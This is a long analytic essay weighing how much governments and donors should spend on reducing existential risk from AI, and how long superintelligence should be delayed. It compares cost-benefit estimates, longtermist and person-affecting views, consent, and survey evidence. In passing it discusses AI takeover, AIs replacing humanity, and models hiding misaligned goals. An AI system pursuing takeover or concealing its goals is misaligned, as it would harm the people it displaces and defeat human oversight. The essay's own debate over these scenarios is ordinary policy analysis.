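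### Ord's doubts about the sums

Ord agrees that governments should spend more, but in an online discussion of the chapter he doubted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead them to spend this much. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth as much, so the benefits to Britain would be about a twenty-fifth as large and the package would fail the cost-benefit test badly. Even in the United States, the cautious case passes only narrowly on average. If some parts of the package work much better than others, the worse parts fail and a government should drop them. Ord also said that officials usually distrust large spending decisions that depend on educated guesses.

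Thornley replied that the cautious case used deliberately very cautious assumptions, and that each measure would plausibly pass by itself under more reasonable ones. Smaller countries could share the cost. He agreed that the guesswork was a major problem but pointed out that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high.

Ord's objection is strong against the expensive pandemic measures but weak against the AI research. Even if Britain paid the whole $10 billion and gained only a twenty-fifth as much, it would break even if the research cut the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. That is much harder to achieve than a cut of 1 in 50,000, but not absurd if the risk is as large as Ord thinks.

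### The argument that longtermism overshoots

Shulman and Thornley also argue against basing government policy on future generations. If the absence of those generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for even a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction. Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" is of this kind, and would justify millions of years of delay for a one-percentage-point gain in safety. A government following such reasoning could build sealed underground colonies or pay researchers large salaries to stop working on dangerous technologies, but voters would throw it out for raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care to fund these measures.

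Ord disagreed that longtermism has to lead there. People can think extinction especially bad because it would break a chain of some 10,000 generations, without adding up trillions of future lives. They can also believe that future people matter equally and still limit the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. His own book suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on protecting its future, which he thought was close to the chapter's proposal.

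Thornley answered that the chapter criticizes only the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of future lives. He accepted that other arguments avoid overshooting, but said a government can't use them to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. He also noted that the $400 billion would cover ten years, so it is a much smaller share of income than Ord had supposed.

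It seems that a longtermist can consistently stop short of extreme sacrifice, but only by taking the limit from some principle other than longtermism. A finance ministry needs a number for that limit, and cost-benefit analysis supplies one.

The chapter does allow for concern about the future, to the extent that citizens would willingly pay for it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that do little for the living, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild. People might become willing to give more. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future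 life would be much better than life today.

### Jones and the comparison with Covid-19

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion using the same high value of life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than annual US GDP per person.

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which exposed Americans to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. They gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response, mostly by staying at home. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. But Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody has a comparably reliable way to make AI safer.

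Jones's model includes how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only the present generation counts, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with other values, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, although it is zero in a third of them. If one future generation as large as the present one also counts, the best amount in the main case rises to 29.5%.

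These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Ten years at 15.8% cost each person 1.58 years of income, in return for a cut of a third of a percentage point in the risk of death. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, so that cut is worth about 0.6 years of income, well under half of what people would pay for it. The mismatch seems to come from the units, because the model measures spending in decades of income but the value of life in single years. With both in years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. (This correction is a new calculation from the March 2025 version of the paper, and the averages from the simulations would fall too.)

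The corrected result depends almost entirely on how effective safety spending is. In Jones's main case, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure implies that spending is about 20 times as effective, although their package covers more than AI. At that effectiveness, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 1.5% of GDP a year. Jones also draws a more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios without counting future generations. This could still be right, but only if safety spending is much more effective than he assumes.

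### The price of a life

The effort must save lives at a lower cost to justify a donor's money than to justify a government's. The American government will pay millions of dollars to prevent one American death, while a donor who cares equally about everyone alive can save a child abroad for a few thousand. According to *Our Top Charities*, a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell, saving a life costs about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 with bed nets.

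Suppose donors spend $10 billion on AI safety and this lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that prevents 8 million expected deaths, at $1,250 each. On those assumptions, preventing a death through AI safety costs about a quarter to a third as much as it does through the best health charities, even if future generations are given no weight.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is an assumption. If the same money cut the risk by 0.01 points, each life saved would cost $12,500, and the health charities would be the better choice. The two options are equally cost-effective at a reduction of about 0.03 points.

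Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made an early estimate with much less favourable numbers. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century from all causes, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce it to 0.99%. There were 7.6 billion people alive, with an average of 32.5 years left. He estimated that each year of life saved would cost between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

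That figure is for one year of life, so multiplying it by 32.5 years gives about $300,000 per person. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy for people who care only about the living, since rich countries pay more than this for health care at the margin. He also concluded that it is probably not the best buy, and he thought his assumptions were on the conservative side.

| Estimate | What the money does | Cost per life saved |
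|---|---|---|
| The example above | $10 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's top charities | Prevents deaths from malaria and other childhood diseases | $3,500 to $5,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, realistic case | $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.5 points | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $80,000 |
| Lewis, mean | $1 billion cuts the risk by about 0.0001 points | $300,000 |

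(The costs per life in the last three rows are new calculations. Those for Shulman and Thornley count five billion deaths worldwide in each catastrophe, the minimum under their definition.)

The package that easily passes an American cost-benefit test still costs several times as much per life saved as bed nets. Whether AI catastrophe "deserves priority" for the sake of the living therefore depends on the funder's standard. A government that already pays millions of dollars to prevent one road death has strong reason to fund AI safety. A donor who wants to save lives as cheaply as possible has reason to do so only if they are fairly optimistic about what the money achieves.

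Counting years of life instead of deaths changes this comparison only modestly. Most of the people whom GiveWell's charities save are small children, who have perhaps twice as many years ahead of them as the average person, so the health charities become up to twice as good by comparison. Lewis mentions that survivors might live extremely long lives, which would greatly lower his cost per year of life. But a child saved by a bed net today might live that long too, so this possibility lowers the cost per year of life for both.

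### How big the risk is, and whether money lowers it

If spending removes a fixed share of the risk, the cost of saving a life depends on how large the risk is. The $10 billion in the example removes a hundredth of a 10% risk. If the risk were 1%, the same research would save a tenth as many people.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley warn that in an earlier, similar survey, small changes in wording shifted the answers implausibly.

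Shulman and Thornley also treat Ord's 10% as the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, but his estimate covers every existential catastrophe from AI, including a takeover that left people alive. If half of the 10% came from catastrophes that left people alive, the expected number of living people saved would be half as large.

The effect of money is even harder to estimate. In an online comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a writer for the careers charity 80,000 Hours calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. At GiveWell's current prices, with 8 billion people alive, the limit is between $280 billion and $440 billion. The writer thought the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, but the next might cost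 $100 billion or more because donors would already have funded the best projects.

Another participant doubted that the early projects were so good. Researchers may not yet understand the problem well enough for easy gains to exist, and the participant was unsure whether past work, apart from attracting more people to the field, had done more good than harm.

The most favourable numbers in that discussion, $125 to $1,250 per life, come from a proposal that funders should be willing to pay between $100 million and $1 billion to lower the risk by 0.01 points. As a commenter pointed out, this doesn't show that the reduction can be bought at that price. The example of $10 billion for 0.1 points is at the expensive end of the same range and has no better evidence behind it.

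GiveWell's figures are estimates too, but high-quality studies support them. Nobody can run a controlled trial of whether AI safety funding makes the world safer. A donor who insists on strong evidence will therefore choose bed nets, while one willing to act on a best guess might fund AI safety instead.

Safety measures also overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's example about engineered diseases, safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak destroys civilization. Either measure alone would cut a 1% risk by half a percentage point, but the second one adopted would cut it by only a quarter of a point, because the first would already have removed half the danger. The same presumably applies to AI, where one good method for controlling a system makes a second less valuable.

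If only people now alive count, the timing of a catastrophe also matters. Preventing one that would otherwise come in 80 years does little for most of today's population, who will be dead by then. This is a serious problem for estimates such as Ord's that cover a whole century, but a minor one if the danger is close. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were alive in 2025.

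### Paying for safety and waiting for it

None of these calculations includes what people could lose through delay. They compare lives with money, and the sums are small. The whole $400 billion package would cost each American about $120 a year for ten years, and the AI part about $3 a year. If superintelligence were delayed by a year, the people who died during that year could lose centuries of life.

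In this example, the starting risk is 20% and slow safety research cuts it by only 1% a year. The table compares a year of waiting with a research programme that achieves the same cut immediately, and also includes the faster progress from the earlier worked example. It uses the present death rate and counts only people now alive.

| Choice | Cut in the risk | Expected deaths prevented | Cost to people now alive |
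|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $10 billion on research | 0.2 points | 17 million | $1.20 each |
| Wait a year, with 1% safety progress | 0.2 points | 17 million | 50 million people lose a long life |
| Wait a year, with 10% safety progress | 2 points | 166 million | 50 million people lose a long life |

The first two rows provide the same safety. Someone who cares only about the living should gladly pay $1.20 for it but refuse to wait a year for it, because the wait loses about three long lives for each death it prevents. Waiting a year is worthwhile only in the last row, where research moves ten times as fast.

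In a set of slides on the economics of AI, Jones (2025) reports a result from his 2024 model that even quite cautious people should accept a risk of about 25% if AI would halve death rates. He also argues for spending heavily to reduce that risk. He explains the first result by saying that each person "dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", so only the total risk matters. The same reasoning supports spending to reduce the risk from AI, because doing so lowers the total if it doesn't postpone the cure for cancer.

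Shulman and Thornley also recognize this difference, and they list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that a strong longtermist policy would place on the present generation, because people might miss out on cures for diseases. But their main claim, that a policy for the living would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, is about spending and doesn't apply to launch dates. In the worked case, the best launch date for the living carries an existential risk of 6% to 10%, compared with less than 1% for the best date if every generation counts. No sensible budget for safety research would remove this large difference unless the research also became much faster.

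Funding safety research and delaying launch also affect each other's value. If more money raised safety progress from 1% a year to 10%, the best choice for people now alive would change from launching at once to waiting several years. A pause that a government was right to reject may therefore become worthwhile once it funds safety research properly.

Funding safety and slowing AI are hard to separate in practice. Part of the package's AI funding would pay for work on rules and institutions, and Shulman and Thornley say that safety probably also requires companies to deploy advanced AI cautiously, with time for engineering and tests. Those rules would cost little to write, but following them could delay a launch. If the risk is 20%, a test that delays the launch by a month would deprive about four million people of a long life. The test would still benefit people now alive on balance if it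 lowered the risk by more than about 0.05 percentage points.

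## The dispute over whom the decision should count

The models calculate the consequences of counting different groups of people, but which group to count is a moral question, and people who work on AI disagree sharply about it. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that the decision should rest mainly on people who are alive now or soon will be, and that AI should be developed faster for their sake. Critics of Barnett and Bostrom reply that counting years of life leaves out much of what those same people care about.

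### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett begins with the benefits he expects AI to bring to billions of people now alive, including faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He doubts that specialized medical AI could deliver them. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. Similarly, he thinks a cure for ageing will need general-purpose AI agents. People fear these same systems, and he believes nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful.

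Barnett adds that any AI capable of killing everyone could also do enormous good. Yudkowsky has described an AI that quickly develops molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells, and Barnett replies that such machines could just as easily cure ageing. This is a fair answer to that scenario, but killing is usually easier than curing. Someone could engineer a deadly virus without understanding why people age, so some AI systems may become dangerous well before they are much use against ageing.

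Barnett leaves out the far future because he thinks nobody can predict it. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data. Nobody would accept a devastating war because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees that governments often plan further ahead than they can predict. He makes an exception for extinction, because its effect is predictable even a century ahead. Barnett replies that a delay matters to the far future only if it permanently changes the outcome. If AIs are going to take over anyway, a delay changes only when that happens. This part of the disagreement is about whether safety research works.

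Barnett doubts that safety research works during a pause. Aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because many people used them and engineers fixed the faults that appeared. He expects the same of AI, and he sees no evidence that the good behaviour of current models is a deception. Häggström points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that models are beginning to understand their own situation, which could lead a system with the wrong goals to hide them. The comparison with aeroplanes also assumes that accidents leave people alive to learn from them. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that if society learns by adapting to AI as it spreads, a faster pace makes adapting harder.

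Barnett also prefers a presumption of liberty to a presumption of caution. He knows of no case where society was clearly right to hold back a technology merely because its consequences might be enormous, and he doubts that the world would be better if Britain had industrialized more carefully. Enforcing caution requires coercion, which has its own drawbacks. A commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without creating a global tyranny.

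### How much safety a year of delay must buy

Barnett freely admits that his case depends in large part on the risk being low. He would accept a year's delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a decade's delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. (At today's death rate, the figure is closer to 630 million.)

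In another online exchange, Barnett and two other participants discussed how much extra risk would be acceptable to get advanced AI a year sooner. That amount is also the smallest cut in risk that would justify a year's delay.

| Whose judgement | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Barnett, on common sense | About 1 percentage point |
| Equal weight for every death among people now alive | About 0.7 points |
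| The first participant, on common sense | About 0.1 points |
| The second participant, on what society would endorse | About 0.01 points |
| The first participant's own view, counting future generations | About 0.002 points |

(The second row is a new calculation from the present death rate, for a low starting risk. The last row leaves out other dangers, such as war.)

The first participant thought that most people care more about their children growing up, and about humanity continuing for at least a few generations, than about defeating ageing. Barnett preferred to judge by people's behaviour, noting that they spend heavily on health care and hardly anything on preventing extinction. When the first participant pointed out that people also spend little on ageing research, Barnett replied that a large share of ordinary medical research targets the diseases of old age, and predicted that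 people would eagerly pay for a treatment that worked. The first participant partly conceded the point.

In the worked case from earlier sections, where the risk starts at 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk. That is enough to satisfy everyone in the table, including Barnett, even though the highest figure is 500 times the lowest. If the risk were only 1% and safety progress were 1% a year, the first year would remove 0.01 points, which would satisfy only those in the last two rows. Barnett believes that the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, so his disagreement with many supporters of a pause is at least as much about these facts as about who counts.

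He does disagree morally with longtermists, however. He argues that if more than 10^23 future people each carry significant weight, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing. He calls this "a ghastly moral stance" and says he would reject it even if the risks were higher than he thinks.

### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Barnett says a government that forces companies to stop developing AI harms the people who then die of curable diseases, much as someone would harm a patient by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. A critic instead compares the government to an agency that turns down a research grant. A patient might be right to be angry with the agency, but most people would say the disease caused the death.

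The distinction matters because many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If a launch kills everyone, the people who launched have clearly caused those deaths, but it is debatable whether a pause causes deaths. If a death caused by a launch counts twice as much as a death that a delay fails to prevent, the best delay for people now alive in the worked case rises from eight months to about seven years. (This and the later figures for the worked case are new calculations, using Bostrom's basic model and his 2.5% death rate unless stated otherwise.) If Barnett is right that a forced pause is also a harm, the two kinds of death count equally again and the best delay returns to eight months.

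### If AIs replaced humanity

Longtermists can answer Barnett that even a small risk is serious when it threatens the whole future, but he replies that AI may not do that. An asteroid that killed everyone could leave the planet without intelligent life, whereas AIs that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilization and perhaps settle space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but a utilitarian who cares equally about all minds has no built-in reason to prefer a human future to an AI one. Barnett suspects that many supporters of delay mistake their attachment to the human species for a utilitarian concern.

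He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay in other ways. AIs might not be conscious, so their civilization might contain nothing of value, or they might pursue goals that produce less well-being than human ones. But he says supporters of delay rarely defend either claim. Many of them hold that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs, not on what it is made of, which suggests that advanced AIs could be conscious. He thinks so little is known about the goals AIs would have that utilitarians should suspend judgement about them.

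One reader objected that Barnett was shifting the burden of proof, since the claim that an AI civilization would be about as valuable as a human one is itself very strong. Another objection was that people value many things besides pleasant experience, and AIs would probably not value the same things. Barnett asked whose values these were, given how much people differ. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how arbitrary they sound.

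The long-term stakes remain even if we suspend judgement. If an AI future would be worth, on average, 99% as much as a human one, a takeover would lose 1% of the future's value. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about ten million years of delay, so reducing takeover risk by one point would still be worth about 100,000 years. If the AI future were 1% better on average, a strict utilitarian should want the takeover. The stakes vanish only if the two futures have almost exactly the same expected value, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

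A strict utilitarian needs an estimate of how good an AI future would be, and nobody has a reliable one. This uncertainty weakens the usual longtermist case for delay without justifying speed. There is also some slight reason for pessimism, since an AI that killed eight billion people to get its way might not treat other minds well either.

### What years of life leave out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments under Bostrom's paper that counting only people now alive does not have to mean counting only their years of life. People also want their children to have happy lives and the world to go on, and some want to live in a world they understand, but a sum of quality-adjusted life-years leaves these wishes out.

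Bostrom replied that he had covered concern for children, and that concern for parents has the opposite effect. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize extinction risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

That last reply seems mistaken. A woman of 70 who wants humanity to survive her is alive now, and a catastrophe would defeat something she wants. Habryka made a similar point about the paper's subtitle, which refers to considerations for "existing people". Existing people care about the future, so their concerns are broader than the welfare of existing people.

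Caring about humanity's survival delays the best launch date more when people place less value on the extra years of life a successful launch would give them. In the worked case, if everyone values humanity's survival as much as 40 years of their own life, whether or not they live to see it, the best delay rises only from eight months to 11. This is because 40 years is small compared with the 1,400 years a successful launch offers. With a 3% discount rate, those extra years are worth far less today. If people then value humanity's survival as much as all of their remaining ordinary life, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to nearly seven.

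Some people may not want the 1,400 years. One commenter said most people give radical life extension no priority, and asked which version of the model could represent them. None of Bostrom's main tables represents them, but his method can. If a launch made life twice as good without lengthening it, the best delay in the worked case would be seven years. If it made life neither longer nor better, the living would have no reason to launch.

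### Whether governments count only the living

Habryka's larger complaint is that the person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses it, counts human extinction as no loss beyond the deaths of those alive. He compared using it to taking the standpoint of a sociopath who will kill anyone to stay alive. He also argued that, under this view, every earlier generation should have gambled the world on a slim hope of immortality. That is correct in the simplest launch-or-never model, where a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is enough to justify the gamble.

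According to Habryka, no government holds the view in Bostrom's paper, on which it would be no loss in itself if everyone in the world became infertile, so long as those already alive went on to lead happy lives. Climate policies look decades ahead, and rules for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years. He is confident that almost any politician would call such universal infertility extremely bad.

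Bostrom thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" is a better description of what governments do than "benefit all possible future people", though he does not claim that they follow any one moral theory. They spend much less on climate change and nuclear waste than on amenities for the present population, and they leave large debts to later generations. They also care relatively little about people now living in other countries.

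Both positions can be right, because a government can care more about its present citizens and still regard extinction as a terrible loss. Its spending is poor evidence of how it regards extinction. Shulman and Thornley's calculations suggest that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes even if only people now alive count, so the low spending may come from doubt or neglect rather than indifference to later generations.

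### Killing everyone with some probability, or some people for certain

The commenter who worked out the 10% sacrifice raised a different problem. Bostrom notes that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. His basic model therefore scores a launch with a chance R of killing everyone the same as one that is sure to kill a share R of people and give the rest very long lives.

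With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. The matching deal would kill 32% of people, about 2.6 billion, for the benefit of the others. Almost everyone would call that an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to a 32% gamble with everyone's lives, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. The commenter concluded that the gamble must be at least as bad as the atrocity.

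Bostrom gave two reasons for treating the two cases differently. Killing a random group of people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the same number die. Although a lottery would give everybody an equal chance, it would also leave some people dead and others with centuries to live, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

The second reason does distinguish the two cases, since a failed launch would at least treat everyone alike. The first reason applies better to a bystander than to the people making the decision. A citizen who doesn't campaign against AI is allowing it to progress, but a company plays a far more active part when it launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone.

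### Outcomes worse than death

In Bostrom's models, a launch mainly ends in either a very long life or death. One commenter thought people underestimate the likelihood of a third outcome, in which the rich and powerful make AI obey them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. The commenter saw little reason in history to expect them to be kind. Others answered that machines would remove the economic motive for forced labour, and that even selfish rulers might be generous if it required almost no sacrifice. The first commenter replied that powerful people also enjoy dominance for its own sake.

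One reader supposed that Bostrom had left out fates worse than death because he considered them "arcane", his word for exotic considerations such as aliens and simulated worlds. Another replied that such fates happen every day, and that medicine able to rebuild the body would also make far worse ones possible.

The models can include these outcomes. If a life of oppression were as bad as a long healthy life is good, and lasted as long, each percentage point of its probability would count as much as two points of extinction risk. If such a life were ten times as bad, a 9% chance of it would make never launching better for people now alive, even with no risk of extinction.

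This is a reason for caution, but it supports a delay only if waiting makes the outcome less likely. Research on controlling AI wouldn't help if the danger came from the people in control, and it could increase their power by making AI more obedient. The extra time would have to go into laws and institutions that prevent any small group from holding that power.

### Consent

Even a correct calculation of what is good for people doesn't settle who may act on it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a bridge begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to save five minutes by jumping the gap. A sane passenger would decline, because the jump carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

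Bostrom would presumably say that far more than five minutes is at stake. If a passenger were having a heart attack, a 1% risk might be worth taking, but the other passengers would still expect the driver to ask them first.

In his reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström says that requiring the consent of everyone on Earth would amount to banning superintelligence, which he considers too strict. He asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also rejects the argument that people's stated wishes can be overridden because they are confused about what they really want. He accepts some paternalism, but not exposing people to a 95% risk of death for a chance at radical life extension.

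Kulveit made a related criticism of the surgery comparison. Patients decide about their own operations, whereas Bostrom's calculations seem to assume a planner who decides by adding up everyone's welfare. Bostrom answered that the patient would still make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. He thinks working out the consequences is useful whoever ought to decide, particularly since the actual decision will probably not come from an ideal process.

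A majority vote would be fairer than a decision by one company, but it would not fully solve the problem. If 60% of people voted to launch at a 10% risk, the other 40% would face the same danger without having agreed to it. A vote for a long pause would likewise seriously harm 80-year-olds who had voted against it. Future generations couldn't take part in either vote.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He describes it as a possible part of a more complex view, or as one caucus in a "moral parliament", a method for making decisions when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how plausible it seems, and its imaginary delegates bargain with the others. To bargain well, they need to know what each theory recommends. Bostrom adds that he took the impersonal view in his earlier papers,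 which he thinks is even further from how governments behave than the person-affecting view, and that philosophers often work through one position at a time.

Habryka agreed that this can be valuable, but complained that the paper doesn't keep to its own conditions. In Habryka's view, it should say that surgery is the appropriate comparison for superintelligence if only the welfare of the living counts, but it leaves out that condition. Kulveit and Häggström both expected people to repeat the slogans and forget the restrictions, which Bostrom conceded was plausible. The paper states that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

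In the worked example of how the two sides might bargain, delegates for people now alive want to wait eight months, while delegates for every generation want to wait 29 years if the extinction hazard from other causes is 0.1% a year. An 11-year delay would shorten the life expectancy of people now alive by about a tenth, but it would provide about three-quarters of the improvement in humanity's chance of survival that a 29-year delay would. Because so much of the improvement comes in the first decade, the two sides have good reason to settle on a delay of about that length.

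### Mixed views

Some philosophers combine both concerns in a single theory. Richard Yetter Chappell argues that we have strong reasons to care about people who already exist and weaker reasons to bring more good lives into existence. He points out that having another baby is no substitute for saving a drowning child. But he also rejects the narrow person-affecting view's implication that a utopia is no better than a barren rock if nobody in the utopia exists yet.

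Weak reasons can add up if there are enough possible people. If each future life has a tenth of the weight of a present one and 30 billion people are still to be born, they count for as much as three billion living people. The best delay in the worked case then rises from eight months to about three years. If the future holds 5 × 10^16 people, as in MacAskill's example, and each has a weight of one in a million, they count for six times as much as everyone now alive, and the best delay is about 18 years. These figures are for an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year and future lives as long and as good as lives after a successful launch. Chappell's view therefore supports a longer delay, but how much longer depends on the weight and the number of future people, and he doesn't claim to know the right balance between near-term and long-term aims.

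Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, avoids this arithmetic. He thinks philosophers concentrate too much on the total welfare of possible people and overlook the reasons we already have to care about the future. He lists reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity, which all come from our attachment to things that exist now. Someone who loves music or a language, for example, has reason to want people to continue it. These reasons support a wish for the chain of generations to continue indefinitely, in conditions that allow people to flourish.

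On Scheffler's view, extinction would be a great loss regardless of how many people would have lived in the future. A delay of some years would do little damage to the chain of generations, and even a permanent ban on superintelligence would not be a catastrophe if people went on living well. But people's attachments also give them strong reasons to save the parents and friends they have now. His view therefore supports a substantial delay for a real gain in safety, but not a delay of millions of years for a tiny gain.

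Scheffler's view also offers an answer to Barnett's charge of favouring one's own species. A father who saves his own child first need not think the child is worth more than others, and people can likewise want humanity to continue without believing that human minds are superior to artificial ones. Its weakness is that it starts from what people happen to care about. Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler shows only that future generations already matter to us, when the question is whether they should. Someone who felt no attachment to future generations would have no reason of this kind to protect them.

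### What surveys find

Several of these arguments depend on what people want. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad. The figure comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which reports several experiments with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. In the basic version, the 23% said that the difference between the second and third outcomes was bigger than the difference between the first and second. One participant in the argument under Bostrom's paper cited this result as evidence that most people are not longtermists.

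In another version, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and the share choosing the second step rose to 47%. This version is close to Habryka's imaginary question for politicians. With no immediate deaths to distract them, about twice as many people saw the end of humanity as a special loss. People generally thought extinction should be prevented, so the low figure in the basic version doesn't mean they were indifferent to extinction.

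The Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) reports a survey that asked 2,012 American adults whether they personally would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38% said yes, although 68% thought that most other people would want the treatments. More than half had heard nothing about the idea. Their answers might change, as Barnett predicts, if such a treatment existed and their friends were taking it. Still, a calculation that assumes everyone wants 1,400 years of life goes well beyond what most of these people said they wanted.

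In surveys about AI itself, respondents tend to favour caution. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In the poll, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want to wait and people who want a permanent ban, and the poll didn't measure how long the first group would wait or how much proof they would need. Like the YouGov and Fox News polls, it doesn't show what people would choose if they believed that waiting could lead to deaths.
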